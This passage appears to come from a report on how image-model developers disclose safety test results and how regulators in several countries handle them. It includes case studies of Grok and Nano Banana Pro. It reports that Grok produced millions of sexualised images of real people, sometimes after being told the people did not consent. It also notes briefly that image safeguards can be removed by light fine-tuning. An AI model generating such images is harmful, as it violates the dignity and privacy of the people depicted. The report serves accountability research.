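OpenAI has also become less open about outside testers. Its 2025 document on GPT-4o's image generator gave separate results for prompts that outside testers had written. The April 2026 card mentions only a bioweapons expert, without a name or employer, and the September card mentions nobody. OpenAI may still have used outside testers for both models, but readers can't tell from the cards.

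The 2025 document also included bias tests, which reported the gender, race and skin tone of the people in GPT-4o's images. Neither 2026 card has an equivalent. One possible reason is that OpenAI (2025) set out to describe "marginal risks", meaning the risks that a new model adds to those of earlier products. This approach keeps a card short, but makes it easy to drop a test once a problem is no longer new, even if the problem is still there.

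Both 2026 cards also describe ways to identify AI-generated images, including C2PA metadata, which is attached to a file and records where it came from, and an invisible watermark. For Images 2.5, OpenAI adopted SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind. OpenAI doesn't report how often the metadata or the watermark survives when someone crops, compresses or screenshots the image. A newspaper checking a suspicious photograph would need that figure to know how much it could infer from a missing watermark.

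### FLUX 3 launched without image scores

On 23 July 2026, Black Forest Labs announced FLUX 3, a model that generates images, video and audio. In *FLUX 3* (2026), the company published results of video comparisons with eight other models. For images, it said only that tests partway through training showed a significant improvement in handling complex prompts and rendering text.

VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX 3* pointed out that the company had released no image benchmarks, evaluation method, sample sizes or number of raters. The video results also came from an early candidate, which may have differed from the version customers would use.

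Without the sample sizes, readers can't tell whether the closest video results show a real difference. People preferred FLUX 3 to Google's Gemini Omni Flash in 52% of comparisons, which VentureBeat treats as a tie. That would be fair if there were 500 comparisons, because the margin of error would be more than 4 percentage points either way. But with more than about 2,400 independent comparisons, 52% would be significantly different from an even split. The 93% win rate against Luma Ray 3.2 would be convincing even with a small sample.

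The lack of image scores in July was defensible because FLUX 3 Image was not yet available, and a score for an unfinished model could have misled people as easily as informed them. What the company published once people could use the image models matters more.

In October, Black Forest Labs released the open-weight FLUX 3 Image Klein with results from internal evaluations. The model ranked first in generating images from text, editing images and combining several reference images. It scored 91 points higher than the larger FLUX.2 [klein] 9B for generation and 70 points higher for editing. On the standard Elo scale, those leads correspond to winning about 63% and 60% of comparisons between the two models.

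FLUX's developer explained its speed tests better than its quality tests. It disclosed that it timed FLUX on its own servers but timed competitors from the user's end, which adds network delays to their results. This favours FLUX, but readers can take it into account. For the quality ratings, the company didn't report how many people voted or how many prompts they saw.

The evidence for quality improved in December, when Black Forest Labs cited ratings from Artificial Analysis for FLUX 3.1 Image and reported that the model ranked 14 places higher than FLUX 3 Image in third-party rankings. But a 14-place rise could reflect a large or small improvement, depending on how close the ratings of the models in between were.

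At the July launch, the company promised "rigorous safety-testing" before it made each capability generally available. The newer models make that testing more important. FLUX 3 Image Klein accepts up to ten reference images and runs on a graphics card with as little as 8 GB of memory. With FLUX 3.1 Image, a user can paint over a person's outfit in a photograph and replace it while leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. Clothing shops will find this useful, but someone could also try to use it to make a fake nude image of a classmate. The best evidence that the new models resist such requests would come from repeating the outside test used for FLUX.2 and publishing absolute rates this time.

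### What transparency audits check

Outside organisations audit how open developers are, but a good score doesn't necessarily mean that the developer has published its safety results.

AI Accountability Lab's *FLUX.3* (2026) assessed the summary of training data that Black Forest Labs published on a European Union template. It gave the "document" section 92.59 for transparency and 78.95 for usefulness, and the general information section 66.89 and 100. Within the general information section's transparency score, clarity scored only 37.21. A company that wanted to look open could quote the 92.59 and leave out the 37.21. None of the scores concern red teaming or filters, because the summary covers only training data.

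The template limits what a developer has to reveal. In its summary, Black Forest Labs (2026) ticked the box for more than one billion images, the largest of three ranges. The middle range runs from one million to one billion, so even a smaller developer could fill in the form correctly without giving much idea of its dataset's size. Black Forest Labs describes its image data partly as "safety-filtered", but readers can't learn from that phrase what the filters looked for or how much they missed.

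The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* (2026) found that FLUX.2 [dev] has downloadable weights and a model card with sections on risks and licensing. It found no training code, hardware information, scientific paper or list of data sources. The entry has no overall score.

The index records that the card discusses risks, but not whether it gives a failure rate, a common weakness of checklists. "High resilience" and "27 unsafe images out of 3,112" would both count as risk information, although only the second could show that a model had become worse. An audit of image models would be more useful if it checked whether the developer had published the number of prompts, the number of violations, the version tested and the grading method.

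Information about training data can improve safety. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 because the dataset was open to inspection. Outsiders can't make that kind of discovery when a developer keeps its data sources secret, however well it presents its test results.

### Would more detail help attackers?

Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. A published list of prompts that got past the filters would show people how to make forbidden images. It would also make the test less useful, because developers could train their next models to handle those exact prompts without making the models safer in general.

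The risk of helping attackers is a much weaker reason to withhold failure rates. An attacker who knows that a filter misses 4% of violating images still doesn't know how to find one of them. Attackers could learn slightly more from results by category, such as that OpenAI's safeguards block sexual content more reliably than instructions for wrongdoing. But they could learn the same thing by using the product for an afternoon, and OpenAI evidently decided that the benefit to readers outweighed the risk.

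The case for keeping successful attacks secret is stronger for the open-weight FLUX models than for ChatGPT. OpenAI can patch a weakness before describing it, but Black Forest Labs can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

Comparisons between open-weight models may help offenders the most. Black Forest Labs named Hunyuan Image 3.0 as the worst model in its comparison, which gave offenders a hint about what to download. Publishing an absolute failure rate for FLUX.2 as well would have added little to the danger, so withholding it on safety grounds is hard to justify. The ranking was probably still worth publishing, because businesses also need to know which model is safer and offenders already share that kind of information with each other.

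A developer could resolve much of this conflict by giving the full set of prompts to a vetted outside tester and publishing only the counts. The tester could confirm that the prompts were hard enough and that the developer counted the failures fairly.

### Competition, embarrassment and speed

Commercial secrecy is a reasonable ground for not publishing training methods or a filter's exact design, but it doesn't explain well why safety failure rates are missing. A failure rate doesn't help a competitor build a better model, and Google already publishes ratings in which competitors' models beat its own.

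Fear of embarrassment is probably a stronger motive. A company may lose some customers over a bad preference rating, but a report that its model made 27 unsafe images could lead to hostile headlines or appear in a lawsuit. Readers may also mistake the results of an adversarial test for the failure rate in everyday use. OpenAI warns against this twice in the card for Images 2.0. Such warnings are better than withholding the figures, but the first company to publish an honest rate can still look more dangerous than those that publish nothing.

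Time is also a constraint. OpenAI released Images 2.5 140 days after Images 2.0, and Images 2.6 only 57 days after that. Black Forest Labs announced FLUX 3.1 Image 49 days after FLUX 3 Image Klein. A careful outside test with human labelers could easily take up much of the time between releases, especially if the developer wants to retrain the model and test it again.

Automated tests are much quicker to repeat. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 is dated 8 September 2026, the day the model launched, so a fast release schedule doesn't prevent a company from publishing safety rates on time. OpenAI has also published a card for Images 2.6. Adding the number of prompts in each category would take almost no extra work, because OpenAI needed those numbers to calculate the percentages.

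Google already says it may revise its cards as models change, so it could add findings from slower outside tests a few weeks after a release. That would be a sensible compromise for a hosted model, because Google could still tighten the filters if the findings were bad. For an open-weight model, the results need to come before the release, while the developer can still decide to keep the weights private.

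## What must developers tell regulators?

Regulators can learn a good deal about how a developer built an image model, but usually much less about how it performed in safety tests. Among the EU, China, the US, Britain and Australia, only China sets pass rates that an image service must meet before its public launch. None of the five requires a developer to publish how often its model produces images that violate the rules.

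| | Does it reach image models? | Must developers test before release? | Who receives the results? | What becomes public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, most large ones | Only for "systemic risk" models, though a ban on sexual deepfakes requires working safeguards | The AI Office | A summary of the training data |
| China | Yes, if the public can use them | Yes, with minimum pass rates | The internet regulator | A list of approved services |
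| US | Some state laws do | No general duty | Usually nobody | In California, a summary of the training data |
| UK | Only through certain online services | A risk assessment before a significant change | Ofcom | Summaries from the largest services |
| Australia | Yes, through online services | Usually a risk assessment before launch or a material change | The eSafety Commissioner, on request | Usually nothing |

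### When the EU treats an image model as general-purpose

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently do a wide range of tasks. An image model can qualify. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission includes image models because they can produce many kinds of picture for many purposes, though it acknowledges that their abilities are usually narrower than those of language models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gave the same threshold in July 2026.

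A common rule of thumb shows how easily a large image model passes it. For a transformer, the type of network behind FLUX, training compute is roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of pieces of data processed

A model with 32 billion parameters, the size of FLUX.2 [dev], would reach 10²³ FLOP after training on about 127 million pictures, counting repeats, if it handled each picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels as 4,096 patches. A model with 4 billion parameters would need about a billion pictures. These figures are rough because developers often train partly on smaller pictures, which take less computation. Most commercial models probably still reach 10²³ FLOP, but a small one may not.

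The threshold is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model that just sharpens pictures or fills in damaged areas doesn't qualify even if its training took ten times as much computing as the threshold, while an unusually versatile model can qualify below it. The guidelines don't bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

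People who retrain someone else's model seldom take on these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become providers only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. For a 32-billion-parameter model that had only just reached the threshold, that would mean training on about 42 million pictures. Alam and colleagues weakened safeguards on Stable Diffusion by fine-tuning it on about 5,000 pictures. Someone who removes a model's safety training will therefore almost never have to file paperwork with the Commission for doing so.

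### What the AI Office and other developers receive

A provider of a general-purpose model must keep two sets of documents, neither of which has to be public. The first is for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It covers the model's design, training process, data, computing and energy use, and the provider must hand it over on request. The second is for companies that build the model into their own products. It must explain what the model is for, how to integrate it and what its limits are, and the provider must supply it without being asked.

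The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document red-teaming results only if the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that level. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and record the results. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has reached the threshold or will do so.

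A standalone image model would rarely reach that threshold. The 32-billion-parameter model above would have to train on about 12.7 billion full-size pictures. But an image generator built on a leading chat model may pass the threshold because of the computing used to train the chat model. Whether EU law requires adversarial testing can therefore depend more on how a developer built its image generator than on what people can make with it.

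The required tests may have little to do with images. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can follow to show compliance, names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Fake nude images are not among them. A developer could test the underlying chat model thoroughly for all four and still tell the AI Office little about its image filters.

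### Do FLUX's licences earn the open-source exemption?

Providers of open-source models are exempt from both sets of documents only if the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, the provider doesn't charge for it, and the weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. The exemption doesn't apply to systemic-risk models.

FLUX.2 [dev] and the two 9-billion-parameter [klein] models almost certainly fail this test even though anyone can download their weights, because their non-commercial licence doesn't let a shop freely use them to make its advertisements. The two 4-billion-parameter [klein] models probably pass, because they have an Apache 2.0 licence.

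The exemption makes little difference to what regulators learn about safety. Providers of exempt models must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and the documents they can skip don't have to include red-teaming results.

The duties began on 2 August 2025. The AI Office offered to help companies comply during the first year, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The power to run its own evaluation could matter most for image models, since it doesn't depend on what the developer chose to measure. A recall order would do much less against open weights that people have already downloaded. Models on the EU market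 before August 2025, such as GPT-4o's image generator, have until August 2027 to comply.

### What FLUX 3's public summary reveals

Of these documents, only the training-data summary is always public. Black Forest Labs has signed the code of practice and completed the Commission's form for FLUX 3. The form covers where the data came from and how the company handled it, but has no field for safety tests, failure rates or known weaknesses.

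Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists five kinds of training data for FLUX 3: public datasets, licensed data, private data from other third parties, users' prompts and images, and pictures made by earlier FLUX models. The company used data from customers who used FLUX through its developer interface, unless they had opted out. It ran no web crawlers and had none run on its behalf. FLUX 3 may still have learned from scraped pictures, because a supplier could have collected them from the web before selling them.

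Providers must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of their public data of one type, such as images. Black Forest Labs entered "N/a". If that means no dataset exceeded 3%, the company must have used at least 34 public image datasets, since 33 at 3% each would total only 99%. It named Egocentric-100K as an example of a public dataset and named none of the private ones.

The company's official form is least detailed in the part most relevant to safety. Asked how it removed illegal content, the company gave a general answer about "preprocessing, deduplication and filtering" and a link to its policy. It didn't mention its work with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove known CSAM, which it has described in its own publicity.

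The form was apparently late as well. Providers are supposed to complete it before a model enters the EU market. Black Forest Labs gave 16 July as the date the model entered the market and 1 August as the date of version 1.0 of the form.

Overall, the AI Accountability Lab gave Black Forest Labs 76.16% for transparency, a B, and 59.42% for usefulness, a C. The section on data processing, which includes the removal of illegal content, got only 21.74% for usefulness. The evaluators were thinking of people with rights in the training data, such as photographers who want to know whether a company used their work.

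### The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the AI Act, applies much more directly to what image models produce. It bans AI systems that make CSAM or realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

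A provider breaks the ban if it puts a system on the market for the purpose of making such images. It can also break it without any such purpose, if all of the following are true:

- the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training or features;
- users can get them without significant technical modification;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent them and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

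This second route matters most for ordinary image editors. It doesn't require a developer to run a particular test or file a report. But *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which set out the reasoning behind the law, say that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such images. A company would struggle to demonstrate this without testing.

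The reference to the state of the art could also make comparative tests legally useful. If Cinder's results for FLUX.2 hold up, a competitor whose model produces ten times as many violating images would have some trouble arguing that its safeguards match those available.

The law is unclear about how often safeguards may fail. If a disguised prompt gets past them once in 100 tries, a regulator could call the result reproducible, because a persistent user will probably get the image eventually. The developer could reply that its safeguards work 99% of the time. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

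The law is harder to apply to open-weight models because it depends on what counts as a significant technical modification. Switching off a separate filter may take one line of code, and it would be odd to call that significant. If regulators agree, developers of open-weight models will need safeguards inside the weights as well. Retraining the whole model on pornography probably would be significant. Downloading a small add-on that someone else trained falls in between, because the add-on takes skill to make but almost none to use. The recitals allow for "open-source releases" when judging which corrective measures are reasonable, but they don't settle which modifications are significant.

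The ban is narrower than many companies' own policies. Among images of adults, it covers only realistic ones that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so it doesn't cover a cartoon or a picture of someone in swimwear. The recitals list virtual try-on tools among the products that remain lawful if they don't expose intimate parts, so the law doesn't require developers to block every image of a nightgown.

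The CSAM ban doesn't apply where national law provides a defence, and according to the recitals, such a defence can cover red teaming to check compliance. Testers still have to consult each country's criminal law, much as British testers need an authorisation under the UK's new testing defence.

The AI Office enforces the ban when the same company makes the model and the product, as with ChatGPT Images, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. It can demand information and inspect a provider's premises. National authorities handle most other cases, such as an "undressing" app that a small company builds on another developer's open weights. Individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court.

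The Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to assess the risks before they add a feature likely to have a critical impact. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had done so for Grok. Platforms later publish their risk assessments, but they can remove confidential material first. For an image model built into a social network, these published versions are probably the public's best chance of seeing a required assessment of sexual deepfakes.

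The EU also requires providers to mark generated images in a way that software can detect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Developers don't have to publish how often the mark survives cropping or a screenshot.

### China requires a test with a pass mark

China regulates public services more than the models behind them. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Before launch, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers most image generators aimed at the general public. The rules do not cover a company that uses a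 model only internally, and they may not cover one that publishes model weights without offering a service.

The tests come from a Chinese national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but officials rely on it when they review filings, so a company that ignores it is unlikely to get approval. The developer can do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm.

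| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, reviewed by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Generated content, in separate checks by people, keywords and classifiers | 1,000 test questions for each check | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
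| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The developer draws the test questions from a bank of at least 2,000 that must cover 31 risks. Some would be familiar to a Western red team, such as violence, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Others are political, including content that undermines state power or national unity. A high pass rate therefore shows partly that a model conforms to the government's political views, and it can't replace a test for CSAM or non-consensual intimate imagery.

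The pass marks are more lenient than they look, because a service can produce 100 unacceptable results in 1,000 and still pass. In instant mode, 22% of images from OpenAI's Images 2.0 broke policy without its filters and 0.9% with them, so it would have met that 10% limit only with the filters. This comparison only gives a sense of how strict the limit is, because the prompts and rules differ.

The test of training data is even less effective at detecting rare material. A dataset of a billion images could have a 96% pass rate and still contain 40 million unacceptable images. If a collection of 5 billion images contained 1,000 items of CSAM, a random sample of 4,000 would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of including any of them. Developers need hash matching and classifiers to find those images, and a good sampling result is no evidence that they have found them.

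The standard's limit on refusals is the part of most interest to other countries, because regulators usually focus on what a model lets through, which gives developers a reason to block too much. China allows a model to refuse at most 5% of acceptable questions, including questions about Chinese history and culture, gender, age and health. With all its safeguards on, GPT-4o's image generator refused 14.4% of acceptable requests from outside testers. The testers' prompts were much harder than the standard's questions, so comparing the two figures is unfair to OpenAI.

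The provincial office of the CAC reviews the filing before the national office makes the decision. They receive the developer's assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions, which is more than an EU regulator would automatically get about an ordinary image model. The public sees only a list of approved services with details such as the company's name and the filing date. The CAC may therefore hold test results for public services based on Hunyuan Image, Qwen-Image and Seedream, whose developers don't appear to have published any failure rates.

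### American states ask for data, and Washington asks for auditors

No US federal law requires a developer to test an image model before releasing it. Several state laws apply to image models, but most concern training data, watermarks or catastrophic risks.

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) covers the whole FLUX family in three short paragraphs. The company mentions "billions of tokens", purchased data, users' data and synthetic data, but doesn't give the number of images or mention copyright. Its EU form for FLUX 3 is far more detailed because the Commission asked more precise questions. Neither document contains test results.

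Another California law, SB 942, applies to image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. It requires the companies behind them to put a hidden mark in the output and offer a free tool that lets people check whether a picture came from the company's system.

California's SB 53 comes closer to requiring disclosure of safety tests. When a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue releases a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, it must publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and explains how far outside evaluators took part. The law might cover an image generator built on one of the largest chat models. But it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a developer could comply without mentioning fake nudes.

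Texas has banned developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes. "Sole intent" is a much narrower test than the EU's "reasonably foreseeable", and a general-purpose image editor would almost never meet it. But after a complaint, the state's attorney general can ask a developer how it measures performance, what limitations it knows of and how it monitors the system after release. The law also protects some companies that discover a violation through their own red teaming, so they have less reason to avoid testing.

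The White House has taken a voluntary approach. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI, the developer of Grok) signed an accord with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

It is still unclear whether the auditors will examine image models. The accord is about "Super Intelligence", but the administration now uses that term for AI in general, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter, so it could include image models. Nothing announced so far commits the auditors to testing them. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

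Those standards will matter more than the hiring of auditors, because an auditor who checks only that Google has a procedure for approving releases may never see an image. To check whether the procedure works, an auditor would need the number of adversarial prompts tested and the number of failures, which Google leaves out of the model cards for its image models. The accord also doesn't bind Black Forest Labs, whose American company is in San Francisco, or Microsoft, which makes its own image models.

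### Britain and Australia regulate the service

Britain's Online Safety Act applies to services where users can encounter each other's content, to search engines and to pornography sites. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, says an AI tool can fall into any of these groups, for example if users can share the pictures they make with each other. A website that shows each picture only to the person who asked for it may fall outside all three. In February 2026, the government promised to close this kind of gap for AI chatbots.

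A service that lets users share content must assess the risk that people will use it for illegal material, including CSAM and intimate images shared without consent. It must reassess before any significant change to its design or operation, which should include adding an image editor that can alter photographs of real people. A new service has three months from launch to finish its first assessment, so the duty is weaker for a start-up built around an image model than for an established social network that adds one.

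Under the UK's Online Safety Act, a company can base its risk assessment on evidence other than adversarial tests. It has to keep a written record of the assessment, which Ofcom can demand. The largest services have to send their records to Ofcom and summarise the findings for users. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act applies to services, which can include a site where people share models but not a file of weights. Civitai, a model-sharing site, blocked British users in July 2025, citing the burden of the Act.

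Ofcom has also moved to strengthen its recommendations on intimate images. Digital Watch's *UK regulator updates online safety guidance on AI-generated intimate imagery* reports that, under changes Ofcom expected to take effect in autumn 2026, certain platforms should use hash matching to find illegal images, for example with the StopNCII database. Hash matching can stop a known fake from spreading again, but it can't stop a model from making new ones, and a new fake has no hash to match until someone reports it.

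Australia comes closer to a real check before launch. Since December 2024, an industry standard under its own Online Safety Act has applied to a broad range of websites and apps, including generative AI services. A company must generally assess how people might use a service for the most serious illegal material, such as CSAM and terrorist content, before launching it or making a material change that raises the risk. Some types of service are exempt because the standard fixes their risk category in advance.

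The standard has a separate category for AI services that could generate such material and lack controls that make the risk negligible. Companies that provide these services must review and test their models regularly and fix the weaknesses they find. The standard also puts duties on sites that distribute models. This matters for open-weight models because those sites can remove a harmful version even when its creator is anonymous.

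The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, can ask for a company's risk assessment and seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million, but the company doesn't have to publish its results. The standard also focuses on the worst material, so a fake nude of an adult will often fall outside it. In those cases the regulator has to rely on separate powers that mostly apply after somebody has shared the image.

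## How well have tests before release predicted what happened afterwards?

Published tests have been a poor guide to what people later did with image models, mostly because the tests didn't cover those uses. X left Grok out of its published risk reports, and people then used Grok to digitally undress strangers on a huge scale. Google's model card for Nano Banana Pro had no policy on political hoaxes, and in an outside audit the model produced a convincing picture for every false claim tested. OpenAI did publish failure rates for sexual images, but a low average is weak evidence of what a determined attacker can get.

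### What X assessed before Grok could edit photographs

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has a public account on X, the social network that xAI owns. Anyone can tag it beneath another person's post, and it replies there publicly. Grok's image-editing feature launched on 29 December 2025, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain why the setting mattered. Someone who wanted a fake nude of a neighbour used to need a tool, a photograph, a private place to generate the picture and a separate place to publish it. On X, the photograph was often already there, and one reply generated and published the picture. Tests of the image model alone would miss this because they measure which pictures a model will make, not how easily those pictures reach an audience.

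EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. X did assess child sexual abuse material in general. In one report, it called the subject "highly adversarial" but classed the spread of such material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system.

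Those reports cover the platform, so xAI may still have tested the model privately. If it did, either the tests missed some very simple requests or xAI tolerated them. Many users just asked Grok to put a woman in a bikini. A few dozen plainly worded prompts would almost certainly have revealed the problem, and Black Forest Labs' testers routinely try requests to undress people.

xAI may also have seen the results and released the feature anyway. It had added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025, as TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour* notes, so it was more willing than its competitors to allow such images. A post from Grok's account in early January blamed "lapses in safeguards", according to Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. The chatbot writes that account's replies, though, so the post is weak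 evidence of what xAI's staff knew.

### How many sexualised images did Grok make?

On 31 December, Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days to 8 January, against 311,762 in the nine days before. Their New York Times investigation used two AI models to identify sexual images of women, and people checked some of the results.

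The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, took a random sample of Grok's images. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected another sample for the research group AI Forensics. Fontana and colleagues, from Delft University of Technology, studied Grok after X restricted it.

| Researchers | Period | Sample | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
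| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of men, women or children, including in swimwear | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations with images | NCII that a user requested and Grok made | About 3% |

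The three early estimates differ partly because the researchers counted different people. In Bouchaud's sample, women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire, so about 43% of all the images showed women dressed that way. That is close to the Times' 41%, though the two samples barely overlap in time. CCDH's definition was the broadest and would have included Musk's bikini picture.

The 65% figure has a margin of error of less than one percentage point because it comes from a random sample of 20,000. Chance affects estimates of rarer images more. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's table, in which 12,995 sexualised images in the sample became about 3 million when scaled up to the 4.6 million images Grok had made. CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. With so few in the sample,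 the true number could easily lie between 19,000 and 28,000, even if every label was right, so Vergnolle's wording, "at least 23,000", is too firm.

None of the early estimates measured consent. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies tagging Grok came from someone other than the original poster, which makes consent unlikely in many cases. But that figure covers every kind of request, including requests for fact-checks.

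### What X changed in January

Around 8 January, X limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January, it announced that nobody, paying or not, could use Grok on X to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating images of people in revealing clothing where that is illegal, but it didn't name the countries, according to DW.

Conger and colleagues found that after the changes, Grok ignored most requests for bikinis but still drew women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. X did not apply the new restrictions to Grok's separate app and website, so people could still make sexual images there in private.

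Fontana and colleagues measured what remained on X a month later. Ten accounts opened Grok's page of replies at random times each day and saved the latest conversations, usually about 20 at a time. They collected about 2 million conversations, and Grok had made an image in 51,477. An AI model flagged 2,643 as cases where a user had asked for NCII and Grok had complied, or 5.3% of those it could check. After adding human labels, the researchers put the figure at about 1,500, or 3%. The AI labels alone would have overstated the number by about three-quarters. The January estimates also rested mainly on AI labels, so they should be treated with some caution too.

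The 3% could also be too low. The researchers couldn't retrieve the pictures from 1,436 conversations, perhaps because X or the users had deleted them. If all of those had been NCII, the share would have been 5.7%.

The 65% and 3% figures for sexualised images are not comparable, because CCDH counted anyone in swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues counted only pictures that a user had requested as sexual images of a real person. The later study found that the abuse continued throughout the five weeks, at about 40 cases a day in the sample alone. Private individuals made up nearly a quarter of the identified targets, so a block on celebrities would have left many victims unprotected.

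The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) describes a Reuters investigation in which Grok sometimes made sexualised images of people even after users told it those people did not consent.

### Where the investigations stand

No regulator had ruled on the missing risk assessment by early December 2026. The European Commission opened its case in January. According to its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*, the investigation includes whether X complied with its duty to assess major new features before launch.

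A senior Commission official told reporters that there were grounds to believe X had made no such assessment when it rolled out Grok's functions, DW reported. An official also said that X lacked "effective mitigating measures", according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. EDRi, a digital rights network, states outright that X integrated Grok without a meaningful risk assessment. The Commission has yet to prove this, though it may well be true, and Vergnolle still described the outcome as open on 3 December.

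In Britain, Ofcom opened its own investigation on 12 January. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator narrowed the case in October to illegal content, including whether X carried out a suitable risk assessment. It has made no findings on the risk assessment. It did find that some unverified accounts could reach pornography on X. X then fixed this weakness, which was not directly connected to the reports about Grok.

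The British case may reveal little about how xAI tested its model. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, so it can hold only X to account. Ofcom has also refused to release information about X's compliance with the assessment duty. Its reply to a freedom of information request, *Enforcement action against X Twitter under the Online Safety Act*, confirmed only that Ofcom had not penalised X for failing to complete an assessment. The public therefore can't tell whether X wrote a bad assessment of Grok, a good one that it ignored, or none at all.

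### Nano Banana Pro and the 30 false claims

Google released Nano Banana Pro, also called Gemini 3 Pro Image, on 20 November 2025. Less than two weeks later, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, published an audit of it. In the audit, *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) report that the model made a convincing image on the first attempt for all 30 false claims they tested.

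The claims had circulated online in October and November. NewsGuard chose five each on health, American politics, European politics, the Middle East, major brands and Russian influence operations, and wrote a short prompt for each claim. One prompt was for an MSNBC broadcast reporting that Israel had threatened to assassinate two American commentators. Other prompts produced a Russian passport for Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and a chart presenting measles infections as protection against cancer.

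The model complied with all 30 prompts, which is enough to show that it rarely refused requests like these. If its true compliance rate had been below about 90%, the chance of 30 successes out of 30 would have been less than 5%. The results for each topic are much weaker evidence, because five successes out of five are consistent with a true rate as low as about 55%. The audit therefore can't show whether Google's safeguards were equally absent for health and for politics.

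NewsGuard picked claims that suited pictures rather than a random sample, and it sent each prompt once. It didn't give the same 30 prompts to competing models, so the audit doesn't show that Google's model was worse than the others. It also doesn't show how often people use the model for hoaxes. The short prompts didn't state a purpose, and a picture of a false news report could also be satire or a teaching example.

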